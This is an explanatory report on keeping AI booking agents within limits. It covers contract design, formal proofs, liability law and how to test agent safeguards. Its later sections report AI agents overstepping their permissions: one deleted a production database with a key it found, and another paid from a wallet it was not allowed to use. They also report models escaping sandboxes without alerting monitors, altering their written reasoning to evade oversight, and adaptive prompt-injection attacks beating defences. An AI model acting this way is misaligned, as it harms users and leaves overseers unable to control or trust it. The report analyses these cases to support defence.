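Even perfect enforcement can't fix a badly written contract. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The travel contract also doesn't require refundable rooms, so if the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked all three nights, the family gets its 300 euros back but could still owe up to 2,000 euros for rooms it can't use. The agency also gets its fee once the bookings and visa are in place, before anyone has stayed in the rooms.

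The minimum rating kept out the Belvedere, but an overpriced hotel rated 7 could still get the booking by paying a commission. The family could add a clause that requires the agent to book the cheapest room it has found in a hotel rated at least 7, but this would also exclude a much better hotel that costs 10 euros more.

The expert is another weak point, much like the AI judge in a smart contract. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating from the model, and the Airlock would enforce that rating like any other. Recording the answer prevents repeated attempts, but it also makes a mistaken rating permanent unless the contract allows a review when new evidence appears. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile examples before signing.

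The paper also suggests using "formalizer" agents to help draft the contract. A formalizer would translate the family's wishes into clauses, explain the clauses in plain language and look for trips that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want. This seems a good use of AI, because a family would find it easier to reject an absurd itinerary than to spot a missing clause. But the paper doesn't build or test such an agent, and the contract would still be incomplete however carefully it was drafted.

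A contract can also benefit both parties and harm everyone else. Two hotels could sign a contract that prevents either from charging less than 100 euros for a room, which would remove the temptation to undercut that usually breaks up a cartel. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that reliable commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more credible. They suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock will run them.

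### Whether agents can find the proofs in time

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and results in Lean, whose proof checker confirmed that the guarantees follow from the stated assumptions, so a mathematical error is very unlikely. The check can't establish that a real payment provider respects its limits, that a real sandbox has no leaks or that the family chose the right clauses.

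It also doesn't show that the system is practical. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested whether agents can produce the proofs quickly enough or at an acceptable cost, and the proofs in their sample session are only sketches. The obligations in the travel contract should be easy to prove, since Lean's existing tools can handle routine arithmetic and check short lists. More complicated clauses could require a long search for a proof, and no general procedure can settle every obligation the language can express.

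Research on other kinds of proof gives a rough idea of the time and expense involved. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), an AI system that proves programs correct needed an average of 165.2 seconds for each condition. At that speed, proofs for 20 tool calls would take about 55 minutes. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, report that AI systems for mathematical proofs can be prohibitively expensive because they spend so much on failed attempts. Their system estimates whether to pay for another attempt or start again with a new plan, and this cut the cost by an average of 28.9% on a set of competition problems. Both studies deal with much harder problems than checking whether 900 is less than 2,000, so their figures probably overstate what a hotel booking would require.

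Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire before they do, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. A test would also have to count completed tasks, because an Airlock that refused every call would never breach a contract. The published theory covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet show how the family's terms would bind a visa specialist hired by the agency's agent. The researchers leave subcontracts to a second paper.

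## Deciding who answers when a constraint fails

Suppose the family lets its assistant spend at most 600 euros on the third night. A faulty update disables the check, and the assistant books a non-refundable room for 650. The hotel has done nothing wrong and wants its money. Escrow or a proof requirement might have prevented the dispute, but few bookings have either, so ordinary law decides who bears the loss. Most of that law is older than AI agents, and courts have barely begun to apply it to them.

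### Krier's nested layers

Krier describes the rules for an agent as nested layers, like Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which nobody can waive, so no agent may help its user commit fraud. Within the law, the provider may add its own rules, such as refusing subjects that could harm its brand. The user may adjust the agent freely within those two layers. The family can forbid rooms above 600 euros and the provider can refuse to deal with unlicensed sites, but neither can authorise a booking with a stolen card.

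This works for prohibitions because each layer only removes actions, and an agent can always satisfy all three by doing nothing. Duties are harder to nest because they can conflict. If the law requires the provider to keep a record of every action and the family wants nothing stored, the provider can't satisfy both. Krier's order gives the law priority in that case, but it doesn't help when the family and the hotel are subject to different laws, or when the law is unclear and the provider's lawyers decide what the agent will refuse. When the law is unclear, the provider's reading in effect binds its users until a court corrects it.

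Krier relies on competition to keep providers loyal. He expects switching to cost almost nothing and users to identify and abandon bad agents quickly. Anthropic's trial market gives some reason to doubt this, since people with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. A family that can't tell that its assistant favours hotels that pay commission has no reason to switch. Krier accepts that some cases may need more than market forces, and suggests a guaranteed "right to an agent" and oversight of automated governance.

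The larger gap is that the family's nested controls don't cover the hotel, the booking site or the bank. Each can block the booking under its own rules and use that power for its own benefit. A booking site might turn away outside agents for security reasons, or because it wants people to see its advertisements.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US court case has tested whether a website may refuse a customer's agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the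 main US law against hacking.

On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California issued a temporary order barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even if customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August.

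The appeals court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, that "whoever" means a person, and that the court classed the assistant as a tool. The user's browser sent every request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make people criminals merely for using an AI-assisted browser.

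The decision is narrow. A court might rule differently on an assistant that logs in from its provider's servers, even if it makes the same purchase for the same customer. The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service, which can be effective even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ earlier won an appeals ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages wasn't hacking, but it then lost on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

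Contract terms also expose customers to legal claims, because customers have agreed to them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) appears with comments on the ruling by the law professor Eric Goldman, who asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. He sees a conflict, because people may break terms they never checked if every site can forbid agents by contract, but sites also need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic.

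On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon to bar Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026) reports the latest ruling, in which a federal judge in California removed parts of that complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it has yet to prove.

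Amazon doesn't need a court to block an agent it can recognise. In September it shut out Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity says instead that Amazon resists agents because they don't look at advertisements.

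Both motives may be real, since Amazon has customers to protect and a shopping agent of its own to promote. Requiring agents to identify themselves makes them easier to hold accountable, but the case shows that it also makes them easier for a rival to exclude. A law could require agents to identify themselves and large sites to admit them unless there is a specific security problem. Sites would then have a reason to exaggerate security problems, so someone independent would have to judge those claims.

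### A contract that nobody read

If the booking site admits the assistant, the family may be bound by whatever the assistant agrees to. In the US, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the software did or the terms. The Act's official commentary describes such software as its user's tool. For example, if a company programs a computer to reorder stock, the computer's order counts as the company's own.

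The family therefore can't cancel the 650-euro room just because no parent saw the booking. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with the other side's software, such as typing 11 rooms instead of one when the site offers no chance to correct it. But that rule is for mistakes made by a person, and it doesn't clearly cover one made by the family's own software. The rest of contract law still applies, and under Arizona's version of the Act, *Automated transaction contracts*, that law also determines the terms.

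The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), is more detailed, and countries can adopt all or part of it. It attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the two parties have agreed on another procedure. For instance, the family and the hotel could agree that only bookings with a parent's digital signature count. Without such an agreement, the family can't reject the booking merely because it didn't expect the result.

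An optional article makes an exception for some surprises. The hotel may not rely on the assistant's action if both of these conditions hold:

- The family could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The hotel knew, or should have known, that the family didn't expect it.

The 650-euro booking probably fails the second test because the price is ordinary for the room and the hotel never learned of the 600-euro limit. If the assistant had paid 6,500 euros for the same room, the hotel should have noticed. The family would also have a stronger case if its booking request had included the limit. Revealing the limit while haggling would weaken the family's bargaining position, but the assistant could send it with the final request, after the hotel has named its price.

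A Singapore case shows why the wording of such a test matters. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading firm's program to sell one currency for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the firm sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades. The court looked mainly at what the firm's programmer knew when writing the software, and found that the programmer hadn't expected to profit from anyone's mistake. UNCITRAL's test considers all the circumstances and what the other party should have known, so a court applying it might have released the losing side from the trades.

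The same principle applies to sellers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If a hotel's AI agent promises free cancellation, the hotel should expect a court to hold it to that promise.

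### Getting the money back

Under payment law, liability depends instead on whether the customer authorised the charge. US credit card holders owe at most 50 dollars for unauthorised use, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Debit card rules generally do not count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer the card or code, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. These rules were written with people in mind, but a family that gave its AI assistant a card will struggle to show that the assistant had no authority.

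Old permissions make it harder to decide who is responsible. Fortune points out that an app may still hold a valid access token from an approval weeks earlier, which lets it use the account. The shop can check the token but can't tell that today's instruction was to search without buying. A signed mandate such as AP2's would give the family better evidence of what they authorized, if the hotel and the payment company both use it.

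In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record of the card's use doesn't necessarily prove consent. If a parent confirmed 650 euros on the bank's screen, the payment was clearly authorised. If the assistant used a saved card under a general permission, the bank will probably argue that the permission was enough.

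EU rules also let a customer ask for a refund of an authorised payment that a merchant collects. The customer has eight weeks to ask, and qualifies if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The family would have a weak claim over a 650-euro charge for a 650-euro room, even though it had a lower figure in mind. It would have a stronger case if it had set a 600-euro limit with the bank itself and the bank had let the larger charge through.

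A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the contract, so the hotel could still demand the 650 euros. The family also can't use the EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases, because it doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates. Small changes in the facts would lead to different results.

| What happened | Contract with the hotel | Payment | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
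| The assistant ignored a limit the hotel never saw | Probably binding | Probably authorised | The family, unless the provider compensates it |
| A parent approved the price on the phone | Binding | Authorised | The family |
| The request set a maximum of 600 euros, but the hotel charged 650 | Probably no agreement to pay 650 | Open to dispute | The hotel |
| The hotel's page contained a prompt injection | Probably open to cancellation for deception | Open to dispute | The hotel, if the family can prove it |
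| A thief booked with the family's card number | Not the family's contract | Unauthorised | The card issuer or the hotel, apart from a small excess |

In the first case the family has to turn to the provider, whose software failed. EU law requires a digital service to work as described, so an assistant sold with a spending limit should enforce it. The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the service, which do little for a family that paid the provider one euro for the booking. National law decides whether the provider also owes compensation. The family has lost 60 euros if a similar room was available for 590, but it may have lost the whole 650 if it booked another room before noticing the mistake.

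### Paying afterwards or preventing the harm

One way to make such compensation more reliable is to hold the provider liable whenever its assistant breaks a limit the provider promised to enforce. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of tracing responsibility when many agents contribute to a result. The family shouldn't have to work out whether the model, the gateway or a hired booking agent caused the overrun. It could claim from the company that sold it the assistant, and that company could then recover the money from its suppliers.

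Liability also affects how much a provider will spend on checks. Suppose a provider handles a million bookings a year, and one in a thousand breaks a limit and costs a family 100 euros, for a total of 100,000 euros a year. If the provider has to pay for these losses, it is worth spending 40,000 euros a year on a check that prevents 95% of them. If the provider's terms leave the losses with the families, the check only protects its reputation.

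Hardly anyone will sue over 100 euros, so the threat of liability may be weak even where the law is clear. Automatic refunds or claims on behalf of many customers would help. A small provider might also be unable to pay after a large failure. Insurance can cover those losses, and an insurer can charge less for an assistant with a tested spending check.

Insurers find agents difficult to cover because many losses may happen at once. A faulty update that led to 10,000 unwanted bookings at 650 euros each in one night could cost 6.5 million euros. Car accidents are much easier to insure because one driver's crash rarely causes thousands of others. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Some specialist insurers do sell policies for AI errors, so the exclusions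 don't mean the risk is uninsurable.

Instead of relying on compensation, regulators could require checks in advance, as rule 15c3-5 does for US brokers. This protects people even when the provider is insolvent. But it works only for limits that software can check, and a detailed rule could lock in a technique that soon becomes outdated. The broker rule is easier to apply because orders pass through a broker on their way to an exchange. A shopping agent can reach a hotel by many routes, so the closest equivalent would be a duty on card issuers and wallet providers to offer limits that customers can set for each agent. That would give payment companies more power, which is a reason to let customers choose the limits.

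### Agents that refuse to break the law

Liability to the family and a spending check protect the family, but not the people its assistant might harm. If two hotels tell their agents to fix prices and the agents comply, neither hotel will complain. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors address such cases in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article. They argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them.

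O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them legal rights. They begin with a broad set of important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They note that language models can already read and reason about laws as written, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into code. An agent that reads the law itself could recognise an illegal arrangement that no programmer had listed.

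Ciliberto and colleagues have doubts about liability because a fine gives software no reason to behave. This objection is weaker here because the proposal doesn't depend on an agent fearing punishment. Developers would train the agent to treat the law as a limit, and governments could require evidence that it does before allowing its use in sensitive roles. Training can't guarantee this, and the agent might also misread the law.

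The law can also be uncertain. In March 2026 a court found that Perplexity's assistant had probably violated hacking law on Amazon's site, and in August a higher court found that it probably hadn't. A cautious law-following agent might have refused to shop there in the spring and agreed to in the autumn. If the agent also had to follow every website's terms of service, Amazon could control what the agent does there by editing its terms. Limiting the agent's duties to serious public law avoids much of this, but leaves ordinary disputes like the 650-euro booking to contract and consumer law.

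The three approaches suit different failures. Compensation is enough for a modest overcharge if the family can get it without a lawsuit, and a required check is better for irreversible losses. A duty to obey the law helps most when the principal wants the harm to happen. None replaces the others, but requiring all three for every hotel booking would cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

### Which rules are binding

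Many official texts now deal with agents, but much of the newest material is voluntary. The European Law Institute, an association of legal experts, adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) followed in May 2026 as a draft that the institute had not yet approved. Neither text binds anyone unless a legislature or the parties to a contract adopt it.

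| Text | Status | What it means for the family's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Binding in 49 US states | Its bookings can form contracts without human review |
| US and EU payment rules | Binding | The family can recover unauthorised payments, within limits |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties starting in stages | People who deal with it must be able to tell that it is an AI |
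| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026, through national laws | Makers are liable for injury, property damage or lost data, but not for overspending alone |
| UNCITRAL's model law | Voluntary until a country enacts it | The family generally answers for its bookings, with a possible exception for surprises |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Voluntary | Its provider should limit its powers, name accountable people and inform users |
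| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | Voluntary | It may eventually follow common standards for identity and security |
| AI AGENT Act | A US Senate bill | It would have to keep records of its actions |

The AI AGENT Act could give official standards a larger role. According to Fortune, it would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user has delegated authority to an agent and to keep auditable records. The act would also define a class of agents whose authority is limited, documented and revocable. These measures would help establish who authorised a booking, but not who pays for a mistake.

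Consumer and competition authorities can act without new laws because existing ones apply to businesses that use software. In guidance from March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for their AI agents' dealings with consumers, much as they are for their employees'. The guidance is advisory, but it rests on binding consumer law, which the authority can enforce with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims about what an agent will do.

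The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also compare a pricing program to an employee under the firm's control. Two hotels that agree to fix prices through their agents break competition law, just as they would if they agreed by telephone. But a violation generally requires some agreement or coordination between the firms. If their programs separately learn to keep rooms at 100 euros, as in the earlier example, guests may pay the same inflated price without anyone breaking the law.

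Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice without any new law. A court may treat a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful provider would have done, and an insurer may refuse cover to a provider that ignores it. A card network could require every hotel that takes its cards to accept only agents that meet a standard. This might spread good checks faster than legislation, but it would also let a private company decide which agents can book a room. A provider whose agent was rejected would need somewhere to appeal.

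## Testing whether the constraints hold

A court, an insurer or a card network can hold a provider to a spending limit only if someone can find out whether the limit works. Suppose the provider tells the family that its assistant "cannot" spend more than 2,000 euros on the trip. This claim covers every way of spending the family's money, including ways nobody has tried, so a few trips booked within budget prove very little. A tester has to look for ways around the check, request bookings it should refuse, and see what happens when the check itself fails.

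### Every route to the money

The tester first lists every way the assistant could spend the family's money. It could use the booking tool, type a saved card number into a web form, use a hotel account that has the card on file, hire another agent, or schedule a program to pay later. For each route, the tester has to find the program that checks the amount or show that the assistant can't use that route.

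*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) gives a general list of 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. Five of them can be caught only by a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. For example, a background program may keep running after the tool call that started it has ended, or the agent may hand a job to the computer's scheduler.

Adding more checks doesn't always cover more routes. In one test by Toyoda and colleagues, a gateway and the agent software's own permission checks together covered all seven tool calls, but eight other actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. A kernel check could in principle cover 13 of the 15 routes, but *ActPlane*, the kernel check they tested, missed all seven tool calls because it wasn't set up to watch them.

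Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the 15 routes and worked out the rest by analysis, so a tester should try each one on the real system. A capable agent can help find routes missing from the list. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems, and set off a security alert. This incident is also a reason to test with play money and isolated accounts.

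### Requests that the check should refuse

Most published tests attack the agent and count how often the attacker succeeds. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) points out that this count doesn't show whether the model ignored the attack or a software check blocked it. If the model ignored every attack, the check may never have run. The tester should therefore also send forbidden requests straight to the check, as if an attacker had already fooled the model.

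| Request, with 1,300 euros already committed | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A room for 700 euros, fees included | Allow |
| A room for 700.01 euros, fees included | Refuse |
| A room for 690 euros plus a 25-euro cleaning fee | Refuse |
| A room for 650 pounds, at 1.15 euros to the pound | Refuse |
| A room whose fees the software can't find | Refuse |
| Two 650-euro rooms at the same instant | Allow only one |
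| A "room" for minus 500 euros, then one for 1,100 | Refuse both |

A refusal message doesn't prove that nothing happened. Toyoda and colleagues count a refusal only if a separate sensor in the kernel finds no trace of the forbidden action. The family's tester can search the bank's and hotel's records for charges and reservations. Toyoda and colleagues also start every run with an action that the policy must refuse, because a check may not work as soon as it starts.

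The test itself can fail unnoticed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test program that stops if it can't place the malicious text where the agent should find it, because an attack that never reaches the agent will fail whether or not the defence works. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, discard any run in which the agent's software should have called the defence but didn't. They report the number of discarded runs and technical failures next to each success rate, so readers can see how many valid runs the rate is based on.

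### Legitimate bookings that the check blocks

*ActGov* (2026) reports the attack success rate together with the share of legitimate tasks completed, because a check that refused everything would stop every attack. It reports task completion both with and without an attack. The figure for completion under attack matters because a defence can block an attack but also stop the agent from finishing the user's task. If a hotel's page contains a prompt injection, the agent should ignore it and still find the user a room.

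*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations don't report how often a defence wrongly flags legitimate behaviour. According to the survey, a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, for example, would be impractical. Even much lower rates add up over a long task. Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions. If booking a trip takes 50 actions and the errors are independent, about 18% of trips would have at least one false alarm.

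The tester needs a sample of ordinary requests that includes unusual but acceptable ones, such as booking a room that brings the total to 1,999 euros. The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on what the assistant does next. If it finds an equally good room, the family loses little, but if it gives up, they have nowhere to sleep.

### Breaking the check and stopping the agent

A faulty update could disable the check, so the tester should deliberately switch off the checker and request a 500-euro room. The booking should fail because nothing has approved it. If it goes through, an attacker could bypass the check just by crashing the checker. The tester should repeat this with the checker answering too late and with the price list unavailable. After a restart, the checker should still count bookings that it approved but the hotel hasn't confirmed.

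Policy changes need their own tests. An attempt to raise the cap from the assistant's account should fail. In another test, the family lowers the cap to 1,800 euros while a booking that would bring the total to 1,950 is waiting for the hotel. The check should refuse that booking when the hotel is ready, even though it was within the cap when the assistant requested it.

To test halting, the tester can press "stop" while the assistant has three bookings in progress, a hired agent at work and a payment scheduled for midnight. The tester should record how long new actions continue and which payments still go through. Stopping can also do harm if the assistant has cancelled one room and not yet booked the next. The tester should therefore also practise recovery, by cancelling unwanted bookings and restoring records from a backup, and note how long it takes and how much money is lost.

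### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose every attack in a test fails. If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

*highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Attacks, all of which failed | Highest compatible success rate |
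|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 949 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five failed attacks, as in FORGE's small test, are therefore too few to estimate the true rate well. FORGE's larger test had 949 attacks in each round, and about 0.2% got through. At that rate, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attacks succeeds is about 86%. The same formula applies to wrongful refusals. If the check allows all 20 legitimate bookings in a test, it might still block up to 14% of legitimate bookings in use.

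Repeating an attack provides less evidence than trying a new one. *AgentShield* (2026) tested a system that plants fake tools and treats any use of them as a sign that the agent has been hijacked. The test ran 48 attacks three times each on four models in three languages, for 1,728 runs. No attack on the commercial models evaded detection. But one of those models, GPT-5-mini, refused every attack, so there was nothing to detect. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 attacks succeeded and the system detected all of them. Even if those 43 were independent, the system could be missing up to 6.7% of successful attacks. If it had detected 1,728 independent successful attacks without a miss, that limit would be 0.17%.

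Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the danger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in programming tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on those achieved little. An attacker who can choose the target will go for the easier tasks, where the risk is higher than the average shows.

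### Attackers who study the defence

A benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, usually written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can read about the defence and adjust after seeing why an attack failed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attacks that adapted in this way. Their programs generated malicious texts, scored how close each came to working and revised the best ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero.

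One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, as the software in FORGE's larger test also did. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A successful attack presented the malicious steps as prerequisites for the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help.

The 12 defences relied on prompts, training or filters designed to recognise attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which instead checks each tool call against a list of permissions. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then attacked Progent's weak point, the language model that updates the list, with text that described the malicious action as an approved and necessary step. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

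This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one weak model and one style of attack, and the researchers work for a company that builds similar defences. They suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try attacks that use only permitted actions. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

The average combines very different results. With Progent on, the standard attack succeeded in 10.8% of cases on workplace chat tasks, 1.9% on banking tasks and never on office tasks. But it never succeeded on office tasks without Progent either, so we can't judge the defence from those tasks. In a fair test of the family's assistant, attackers would have the policy, see each refusal and get several days, and the results would be reported separately for each kind of task.

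### Three incidents from 2026

On 24 April, a programming agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Kamel (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It then found a key with broad powers in an unrelated file and guessed what the deletion would affect, as The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes.

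The key let the agent bypass the separation between test and live systems. Railway also carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage as the live data. The company needed more than 30 hours to recover, and staff rebuilt recent records from emails, calendars and payment histories. These details come mainly from the founder, who had a reason to blame the suppliers. Even so, a list of routes to the database should have included that key, and a recovery exercise that assumed the loss of the main storage would have exposed the problem with the backups.

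In February, a user jokingly asked a cryptocurrency agent called Lobstar Wilde for a small sum to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent meant to make a small donation but sent its entire balance, worth about 200,000 euros on paper, and nobody could reverse the transfer. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) lists the missing checks, including transfer limits and extra approval for larger sums. A limit of 50 euros per payment would have limited the loss, whether or not the agent believed the story.

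On 26 June, an internal OpenAI model updating a cryptocurrency trading app failed to get the free tokens it needed for testing. It instead paid the test fees from a wallet it had no permission to use (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. The model could spend them without authorisation, so nothing enforced the prohibition at the point of payment. Grigera Naón doesn't say whether OpenAI had left out a check there or the model had got around one.

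### Monitors that judge and rules that calculate

Some developers use a second language model to watch the agent and stop suspicious behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. One finding, from AISI, was that recent models evaded monitoring more often than earlier models did when the monitor saw only their actions.

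Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without alerting the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

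Showing the monitor the agent's written reasoning may help less than it used to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra altered its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

A monitor's error rate applies only to the models used in the test. Anyone who relies on a monitor needs to repeat the test for each new model, with attackers who know how the monitor works. The tester can also give the monitor a set of known violations and count how many it misses. When AISI did this with a monitor for cheating, it still treated the number of cases the monitor found as a minimum.

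These results matter less for a rule that software can check by calculation. If the family has committed 1,300 euros and the assistant requests a room for 715, the total is 2,015 regardless of the assistant's ability. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same distinction between the open-ended question of whether a model has a hidden malicious aim and the question of whether a policy permits a particular action, which software can decide.

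The AISI test is still a warning about complete mediation, because the models were escaping from a sandbox, and an agent that escapes may find a way to pay without passing the budget check. When the provider installs a more capable model, the tester doesn't need to retest the check's arithmetic but should search again for ways around the check.

A judging monitor might also flag a booking that the budget rule permits, such as one at the commission-paying hotel, so it can be worth having both. When both are in use, the tester should test the budget rule with the monitor switched off, because a monitor that stops most forbidden bookings could hide a budget rule that doesn't work.
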